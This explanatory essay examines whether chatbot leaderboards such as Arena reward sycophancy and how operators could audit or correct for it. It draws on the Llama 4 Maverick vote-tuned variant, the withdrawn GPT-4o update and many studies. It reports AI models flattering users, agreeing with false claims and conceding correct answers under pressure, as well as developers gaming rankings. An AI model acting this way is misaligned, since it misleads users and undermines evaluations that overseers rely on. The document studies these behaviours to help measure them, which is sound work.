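For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers counted 27 model versions that Meta was testing privately on Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Arena did not make companies publish every score, so a company could publish only its best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing a Cohere model too rarely.

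Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

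This reply deals with luck. The version with the highest score is probably one that voters like more, but it has probably also had a lucky run. New votes remove the luck and leave the liking in place. Suppose the versions are equally competent, differences in manner spread their true scores with a standard deviation of m points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of c. The part of the winner's lead over the average version that lasts is then, on average,

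k × m² / √(m² + c²)

where k is how many standard deviations the best of the group typically lies above the average. For normally distributed scores, k is about 2.0 for 27 versions and 2.25 for 50. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 versions therefore implies a c of about 5. If m is also 5, the best of 27 versions will look about 14 points better than the average one. New votes would remove 7 of those points. The other 7 would stay, although the winner is right no more often than the versions it beat.

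Developers can also train on Arena's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The result also doesn't show whether the model became more agreeable, because it could have improved by learning what kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

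### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick is the best-documented case of a company showing voters a different model from the one it released. On 5 April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it second. Meta disclosed in small print that it had optimised this version for conversation. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and users soon noticed that it behaved differently.

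Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. It also said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion. The public version ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard.

Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to compare the two versions without access to the experimental model. They gave the public version the same prompts and compared the answers trait by trait. Here a strength of 1 would mean that the experimental version showed more of a trait in every pair, and −1 that the public version did.

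| Trait | Experimental version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| Longer | +0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | +0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question or prompt | +0.92 |
| Friendlier | +0.92 |
| More empathetic | +0.84 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.02 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty | −0.03 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |

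A strength of 0.92 means that the experimental version was more complimentary in at least 92% of pairs. The two versions hardly differed in their willingness to admit uncertainty. Maverick is therefore a case of flattery, warmth and length, and provides little evidence about non-committal answers. It is also weak evidence about false agreement, because Findeis and colleagues list only the ten traits that rose most and the ten that fell most for this comparison, and agreeing with the user is not among them.

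Compliments may have helped the experimental version more than the 2024 votes suggest. Those votes implied an advantage of just 7 points, because one answer had more compliments than the other in only 17% of battles. A model that gave more compliments than an otherwise equal rival in 92% of battles would lead by about 42 points, if the compliments caused the wins and voters did not tire of them. The same calculation gives about 55 points for length. The two figures overlap, since answers with more praise are usually longer. But tone clearly affected the score, because the experimental version fell when Arena adjusted its rankings for sentiment.

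Unlike the company in the opening example, Meta tuned this version for conversation on purpose. The case shows what a developer can do to win votes when it tries, but it doesn't establish that ordinary testing has the same result. The downloadable model differed greatly from this version, and Meta's effort didn't make it as effusive.

### The GPT-4o update

Later the same month, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones (Губайловский, 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

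In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

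The update had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's required pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results. It later called this the wrong decision.

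None of this involved a leaderboard. A thumbs-up rates one answer from a product the person already uses, whereas an Arena voter compares two anonymous answers and may see one that contradicts their view. Both kinds of feedback are weak in that people give them within moments of reading. The A/B test closely resembled the selection described above, and its results favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew after three days.

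How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and no published experiment tests its explanation by adding that signal alone. The complaints also show that a developer can make a model more sycophantic than users like. Similarly, in Naveed and Fain's experiment, strong sycophancy earned no more approval than the baseline model.

### Are newer models more sycophantic?

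If tuning for votes had pushed all models the same way, sycophancy should have grown as Arena became more important. The broadest check is a Stanford University study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The study kept each original set-up and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect. It classed a finding as expired if the effect in September 2026 was a fifth of its original size or less.

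Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had strengthened. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. But one kind of sycophancy had strengthened, in which a model praises something, such as a poem, more highly because the user claims to like it. Губайловский's headline, that AI models flatter more and more, fits that finding but not the group as a whole.

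Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some individual models. A leaderboard compares individual models, so a few sycophantic ones could still move up the rankings after average sycophancy has fallen.

Short challenges may also miss some sycophancy. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had an AI model play a user who is wrong and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. The test put 100 questions with false premises and 100 unethical requests to four commercial systems and three versions of the small open model Olmo 3. Every model gave in more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were most strongly associated with giving in. When a model's written reasoning was available, it often still contained the correct position while the answer conceded the point, so in those cases the model had not simply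 lost track of the facts.

Huang's results compare short conversations with long ones, not old models with new ones, so they don't contradict the Stanford trend. A model that now keeps its answer after one "Are you sure?" may still change it after the tenth. Arena's votes are unlikely to have caused much of this behavior in long conversations, since most of its early conversations ended after one answer.

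Open flattery has fallen since early 2025, at least in ordinary requests. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o and found the following strengths.

| Model | Compliments the user's question or prompt | Agrees more with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.55 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.10 | −0.03 |
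| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users far more than GPT-4o did, but the next Gemini version rarely did. A second annotator, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar fall, from 0.49 to 0.05. Both Gemini models ranked first on Arena when Google released them, so the newer one reached the top with fewer compliments, although it was also more capable.

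The figures for agreement are close to zero partly because many ordinary prompts give a model nothing to agree with. They would not reveal a model that sided with users only in personal disputes. A model can also stop praising the question while still adjusting its verdict on the user's poem, so the table is compatible with the increase that Queen and Zou found in only one kind of praise. All ten models now have successors, for which Findeis and colleagues give no figures.

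### Agreement that begins before any vote

Some sycophancy is present before a developer collects any feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The earliest were base models, which have learned only to predict text. Later versions had also learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and some of those had then been trained on preferences between answers.

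The team used multiple-choice questions and read off the probability the model gave each option, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B". They call the model's initial lead for its own answer the gap:

gap = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

The push is how much the remark reduces this gap. Suppose a model gives 80% to the right answer and 10% to the suggested one, a gap of 2.08. After the remark, it gives them 50% and 40%, so the gap is 0.22 and the push is 1.86. The model keeps its answer, but only narrowly. A model that starts at 98% and 0.5% has a gap of 5.28 and would barely seem to react to the same push. Counting changed answers would therefore make a model that is more confident at the start look less deferential than it is.

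Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, including versions trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. Neither habit therefore requires tuning on votes, though the example answers may have come from models that had learned from human ratings.

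Yao and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those at the top of Arena. Earlier studies also conflict. One that they review found that models become more likely to give in mainly when they are trained on preferences. Another found that base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without a reason.

### AI judges and user profiles

Developers often replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers during training against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether well-meant criteria can reward sycophancy. They picked 20 values likely to have this effect, such as empathy and supportiveness, from thousands and had Claude Opus write criteria for them. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has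 the facts wrong.

The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge whose criteria either emphasised one of the values or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed in an average of 39.9% of test cases when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral. The gap between the first two grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end, so longer training might widen it further. But the team had picked the values to find an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were reversed.

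Telling a model about the user had a larger effect. The team tested 14 models on messages from fictional users and varied the material placed before each message.

| Material before the message | Change in wrongful agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +7.0 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.5 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.4 points |
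| No profile, long conversation reflecting a user's persona | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| No profile, long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.5 points |

The user's own profile increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) found a similar pattern using two weeks of context from 38 real users. Profiles stored in a chatbot's memory were associated with the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also agreed more after synthetic context that came from no user, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

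On Arena, a model has no stored profile of the visitor. Votes there give developers little reason to make a model more deferential to users whose profiles it has, and do little to reveal such deference. A chatbot could so be more sycophantic in daily use than its Arena record suggests, for reasons unrelated to winning votes.

These effects do not show whether votes matter more or less than judges or profiles, because they measure different things. The 8.6-point gap in Arena's votes concerns which answers win, while the 2.95 and 7.0 points concern how often models wrongly agree. To compare the causes, researchers would need to train a model on the votes and measure how much more often it wrongly agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the votes but did not train a model on them.

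The models' baseline rates differed by far more than any of these changes. Without any added material, the share of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the 14 models. Even if votes encourage this behaviour, some developers have kept it almost entirely out of their models, at least on this test.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the votes. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a set of Arena's votes, unaltered, and another on the same set without the battles won by an answer that wrongly agreed with the user. They would replace those battles with others on similar subjects, so that both copies had the same amount of training. If the first copy then agreed with more false claims on new questions, training on the votes for wrongly agreeing answers would have caused the difference.

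## How can an operator detect the effect?

A leaderboard operator can run tests that outsiders can't, because it holds all the votes, can recognise most repeat visitors and chooses which answers people see. It can audit old votes, plant prompts that contain a known falsehood, show people edited versions of one answer, or tell voters the facts and ask them to vote again. Each test takes more effort than the one before and rules out more alternative explanations for a result.

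### Audit past votes

The easiest test uses votes the operator already has, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with Arena's. The operator takes a random sample of battles and labels whether each user's claim is valid. A grader who doesn't know which answer won marks whether each answer agrees with the user. The operator then compares the win rates of agreeing and disagreeing answers, separately for valid and invalid claims.

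The most important battles are those where the user's claim was false and only one answer agreed with it. If the agreeing answer wins more than half of these battles, the result is positive for a sycophancy effect. Battles about true claims are a useful comparison, because a voter who rewards accuracy should favour agreement with true claims and pushback on false ones.

To audit hedging, an operator needs a different label, one that records whether the answer was available to the model. Voters are right to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", but when they prefer an invented answer, they reward fabrication.

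A positive result may still come from something other than agreement. Comparing only battles between the same two models helps, since which model agrees varies from battle to battle, but the answers can also differ in ways nobody measured.

Grading errors can hide an effect or invent one. Suppose the grader picks the wrong answer as the agreeing one in a share e of battles, regardless of how people voted. If the true win rate is w, the operator will measure

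0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (w − 0.5)

If the grader mislabels 20% of pairs at random, a true win rate of 60% will appear as 56%. Mistaking warmth for agreement is a worse error, because if voters like warmth, the audit will find a preference for agreement even where none exists.

### Plant false premises

The operator can write prompts that contain false claims instead of searching for them. One such prompt might be "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?", when in fact he didn't. One answer corrects the premise and the other explains the supposed failure. The operator suggests the prompt to visitors, or gives it to a paid panel, and counts how often people prefer the correction.

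If the correction wins less than half the time, the leaderboard is rewarding a false answer. Voters may prefer answers that agree with the question, or many may believe the story about Einstein. To distinguish these explanations, the operator can show other voters the same pair of answers after a neutral question, such as how good Einstein was at mathematics. If the false answer wins 40% of votes after the neutral question and 50% after the loaded one, the premise has added ten percentage points.

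People who click on a suggested prompt, however, have no stake in its premise and may accept a correction more readily than someone defending their own belief. The same is true of the crowdworkers in the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues. An operator could ask panel members some true-or-false questions, then give each person a prompt built on a mistake they made. Without a few days between the two steps, people may guess the purpose and vote more carefully than usual.

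### Change one answer and nothing else

An experiment gives stronger evidence. For each prompt, the operator makes a second version of the model's answer that differs only in whether it agrees with the user, then randomly chooses which version to show against a rival model's answer. Voters and prompts are then alike on average for both versions, so if the agreeing version wins more often, agreement caused the difference. The same method works for hedging, with one version that commits to an answer and one that doesn't.

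It is difficult to write two replies that differ only in sycophancy. *FIGS*, a sycophancy test by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), includes 50 pairs of replies to people asking for advice. The replies in each pair share a sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, and each is 90 to 140 words long. One ends with the conclusion that the evidence supports, and the other endorses whatever the user wants. The researchers built these pairs to check AI graders, but an operator could show similar ones to voters.

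*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check what a chatbot tells them, used four answers to each question: a correct and an incorrect one, each in a neutral and a warm style. The researchers based each warm answer on its neutral counterpart so that only the style would differ. They also trimmed the correct and incorrect answers to make them similar in structure. An operator with four such versions could check whether warmth helps wrong answers more than right ones.

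An AI model that rewrites an answer to add a trait may also tidy its grammar or make it longer. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite an answer to add a trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. People compared the two rewrites without seeing the original, so any side effect of rewriting should appear in both.

The study tested sycophancy, vagueness and three other traits this way, with 100 pairs per trait and three human judgements of each pair. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. But with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test could easily miss a true preference of 55%. The judges also hadn't expressed the opinions that the answers flattered.

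AI models trained to predict human preferences disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs that tested vagueness, and they favoured vague answers more than people did. This suggests that people leaned towards the specific version. But the questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly poor, and people may tolerate vagueness more when they ask for personal advice.

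Both sets of rewrites mix agreement with praise. In a published example from *FIGS*, the endorsing reply calls the user "an incredible parent", and one of the sycophantic rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues effusively praises an "insightful question". To measure agreement alone, an operator should have people who don't know the purpose of the test rate both versions for warmth, praise and clarity, and discard pairs that differ in these qualities. The operator should also use only harmless claims and tell participants the truth afterwards.

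### Show voters the facts and ask again

None of these tests fully explains why a voter chose a false answer. The voter may not have known it was false, or may have liked it anyway. To find out, the operator can record a vote, show the voter a verified answer to the question, and ask for a second vote on the same pair.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters first choose the answer that agrees with a false claim. After seeing the facts, 45 of them switch to the correction, while 2 of the other 40 switch to the agreeing answer. The agreeing answer's share falls from 60% to 17%, so most of its support came from people who didn't know the claim was false. If only 5 of the 60 had switched, the operator would have evidence that voters like agreement even when they know the claim is false.

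Some of those voters may switch because the operator has hinted at the "right" vote. Explanations can also be persuasive in themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models changed how plausible people thought an answer was. The operator therefore needs a control group that votes twice but sees a note of similar length that is irrelevant to the claim. Other voters may stick with their first choice just to be consistent. The operator can measure this effect by adding a third group that sees the facts before casting its only vote.

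The closest experiment so far is *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), which showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent to be in its training data. One answer included a warning that ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this to participants, who still preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices.

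The researchers added a fact-check after each choice for another 80 people. Participants had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The preference for falsehood barely changed, at 68.3%.

The significance tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made five. Counting each of the 71 people once would widen the margin of error to about 11 points, but a clear majority would still favor the false answer. The result is still harder to interpret than it looks. Participants earned 50 cents and had no use for the information, so they may have picked whichever answer was more interesting to read. When asked directly, they also rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Nobody voted twice on the same pair, so the experiment doesn't show how learning the facts changes a vote.

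### How many votes a test needs

A small effect takes a surprising number of votes to detect. If people have no preference, each answer should win 50% of decided votes, meaning votes that aren't ties. To detect a true win rate of p, an operator needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

decided votes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real effect (its "power"). For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives roughly 780 votes.

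An audit has to start with many more battles than that, because most battles either contain no false claim or have two answers that respond to the claim in the same way. In the Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled, exactly one of the two answers wrongly agreed in about 2,500 of at most 50,000 battles, or one in twenty. The last column of the table assumes the same rate.

| True win rate of the agreeing answer | Lead on Arena's scale | Decided votes needed | Battles to sample for an audit |
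|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 190 | 3,900 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 | 15,600 |
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 | 98,000 |
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 | 390,000 |

With those 2,500 battles, the estimated 55% win rate for wrongful agreement has a range of about 53% to 57%. Arena has tens of millions of votes, enough for even the last row of the table, but a paid panel could not supply that many. Tests with a control group need more votes than tests without one, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 votes in each group.

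Careless votes further increase the number of votes the operator needs. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a 55% preference shrinks to 54.5%, and the number needed rises from about 780 to about 970. The operator can't easily filter such votes out. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) reports that four committed computer science students showed little agreement beyond chance (kappas from −0.12 to 0.27) when they compared answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style. A filter that removed people who disagree with others would therefore remove honest voters too. In the paper's separate simulation with 55,000 Arena votes, making 10% of them random moved two of three models by five places.

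Repeat voters are a bigger trap. If each person casts m votes, and ρ is the correlation between one person's votes, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five votes each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and 780 votes become about 1,400.

### A natural experiment with refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), estimated cause and effect from old chat logs, without running an experiment. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil an identical request in another. If chance decides who gets the refusal, comparing what the two users do next works much like an experiment.

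Kireyev used 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. An AI judge marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message. The analysis covered only prompts with some sign of risk, since models rarely refuse anything else. Kireyev analyzed each model separately in each pool of conversations. Of the 19 resulting combinations, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

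Exact duplicates are too scarce to carry the whole calculation. Kireyev therefore also trained models to make two predictions from a prompt's meaning and risk score: the probability e that the model would refuse, and the probability m that the user would continue if it didn't. Let Y be 1 if the user actually continued and 0 if not, and let r be the overall share of conversations with a refusal. Each conversation then contributes

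(Y − m) / r if the model refused

−[e / (1 − e)] × (Y − m) / r if the model answered

and the average of all these contributions is the estimated effect of a refusal.

One user asked GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. The same request appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and complied once. After one refusal, the user left. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%, so with r at 0.163, that conversation contributes −1.80. The user who got the episode also left, against a predicted 37% chance of continuing, and that conversation contributes +2.24. This second term corrects for predictions that overestimate how likely users are to continue after an answer. Across all 36,410 conversations in the group, the average contribution was −0.134, so a refusal made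 users about 13 percentage points less likely to continue.

| Model and prompts | Effect of a refusal on continuing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | −13.4 points | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky prompts | −9.8 points | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 points | −12.6 to −2.7 |
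| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 points | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 points | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky prompts | −0.2 points | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts | +8.2 points | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals clearly drove users away in 7 of the 13 groups, by about 3 to 17 points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. GPT-4o appears twice with different results, so the effect depends partly on who is asking.

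Simply comparing refusals with answers would have given badly wrong results for some models. Koala's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted effect was only 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

Ignoring repeat users would have produced a false discovery. Treating every conversation as independent would give an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which looks like firm evidence that refusals keep people talking. Accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, so the 29,936 conversations in that group carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

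The estimates still depend on the assumption that nothing outside the prompt's meaning and risk score affects both refusing and leaving. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. In 6 of the 13 groups, it would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal. Kireyev also repeated the analysis with a second AI judge, which agreed with the first on 89% of replies. The large GPT-4 effects remained, but some of the smaller ones were no longer statistically significant.

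Continuing a conversation also doesn't mean that the user liked the answer. Of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. In the GPT-3.5 group, 41% of the follow-ups were blank messages, which make the model try again. The study therefore doesn't show how many votes a model loses by refusing.

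An operator could apply the design to votes, and Kireyev suggests using it for hedging and length. For agreement, the operator would look for near-identical prompts on which the same model sometimes agreed and sometimes pushed back, then compare how it fared in each case against similar opponents. Comparing a model with itself removes the differences between models that weaken an ordinary audit. The estimate becomes imprecise when a model's behavior varies too little. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of its risky prompts, which was too many for a precise estimate, and a model that nearly always agreed with users would be just as hard to measure.

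### When the measurements disagree

All of these tests need a rule for deciding which answers are sycophantic, and researchers don't agree on one. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that Google's Gemini models ranked as the most sycophantic in one well-known test, SycEval, and the least sycophantic in another, ELEPHANT. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how many the model changes. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in replies to people seeking advice. Both rankings could be right, because a model can resist one kind of pressure and not the other.

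The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on how researchers apply pressure. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), an AI-played user discussed 38 contested topics with 13 assistants. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued a side without asking for one.

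Experts don't agree on what counts as sycophantic either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, though the average of all 106 reached 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a panel of three would have a reliability of about 0.40, and reaching 0.8 would take 18 experts. An operator can avoid much of this disagreement by asking graders whether an answer endorsed a false claim, which is easier to settle than whether it was sycophantic. The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched most human verdicts on that narrower question.

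Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They identify five ways of measuring sycophancy, including giving the model a fictional user and asking it "Are you sure?", and report that none of the studies they reviewed asked people what they perceive as sycophantic. Because the word describes an attempt to win human approval, they recommend calling results obtained without this check "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

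The objection is strong for flattery and tone, because people disagree about where courtesy becomes grovelling, but it is weaker for false agreement. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues called agreeing and disagreeing models objective about equally often, so a test that relied on perception would miss the cases in which sycophancy is most effective. Researchers have also begun to ask users what they perceive. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found three kinds of perceived sycophancy (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), which users disliked to different degrees.

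AI graders add their own errors. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval on 400 questions, GPT-4o flagged 93 replies as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same replies and instructions, flagged 40, and only 29 replies were on both lists. The researchers read by hand the 20 of Gemini's 40 that their own AI judge had judged not sycophantic. In 9, the model had rightly corrected a mistake, which SycEval counts as sycophancy because the answer changed. In the other 11, the model had kept a correct answer and Gemini had misread the reply.

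Pulipaka and colleagues ran ELEPHANT's grader for emotional validation on their 50 matched pairs. It flagged all 50 replies that were warm but reached the right conclusion, and 48 of the 50 that endorsed the user. An operator who used it to audit votes would be measuring sympathy rather than sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues are promoting a rival test, and their comparison relies partly on their own AI judge, but the matched pairs show the problem clearly.

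Even a grader that labels answers well shouldn't replace human voters. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An operator who simulated the vote with AI judges would find a large effect that human voters may not show.

### What an audit should publish

An operator who audits for this effect should define the behaviour by what an answer does and give examples of borderline cases. They should also report how many battles they sampled, how many they dropped and why, and the win rates for true claims as well as false ones.

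The operator should report the grader's accuracy against human labels alongside the main result, separately for winning and losing answers, because only errors that correlate with the vote can create an apparent effect. The operator should also repeat the analysis with a grader from another developer. The three graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used agreed on the overall preference, but the share of the same answers they marked as wrongly agreeing ranged from 31% to 42%.

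Confidence intervals should account for repeat voters, and the report should give the number of people as well as the number of votes. Readers of an experiment need the edited answers and the ratings that show what else the edits changed. The operator should fix its main comparison before looking at the votes and publish every comparison it made. An operator that tests 20 habits at the 5% level can expect one to appear significant by chance, even if none of them affects votes.

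The audit also has to report each model's rate of the behaviour to show which models gained. These rates are the figures most likely to embarrass a developer, and some developers are Arena's customers, so an outside group with access to the anonymised votes should be able to rerun the analysis.

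## Can the effect be removed from the scores by statistics?

If voters reward a habit that a leaderboard's operator doesn't want to measure, the operator can keep the votes and adjust the scores. Arena already does this for length and formatting, and in 2025 it tried the same for tone. Agreement is harder to adjust for, because a model that agrees with the user is often right.

### How style control works

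Li and colleagues described the method in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (LMSYS is the research group that started Arena). A program first counts four things in every answer: its length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each battle, it then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

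If A writes 40 tokens and B writes 20, the difference divided by the total is 20/60, or 0.33. If A writes 520 and B writes 500, it is only 20/1020, or 0.02. Readers hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, so this scale works better here than plain subtraction.

Next, the program rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation. The four rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms:

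log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each γ is a weight shared by all models. The computer fits the strengths and weights together, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by s alone. This ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

In 2024 the weight on length was 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had 1.28 (e^0.249) times the odds of winning. Against an equal model, that is a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. The weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were worth about 5, 4 and 3 points.

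These weights depend on which other variables are in the equation. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the weight on lists then included some of the effect of length.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
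| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models share sixth place because their scores were too close to separate. The small models from OpenAI and xAI fell furthest, and Anthropic's models rose. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own figures the model was sixth both before and after the full correction, and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

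*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena has made at least one exception, returning in August 2025 to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its separate ranking of models with web search, because style affected those votes differently (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). In the default text ranking, much of the advantage that long answers had in the 2024 votes should be gone. An advantage from agreeing with users would remain, except to the extent that agreeable answers are also longer.

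### What counts as a nuisance

Arena has added other corrections that few would dispute. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in these votes it found two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May Arena added a correction term for each bias. An answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality, so removing the effect of position can only help.

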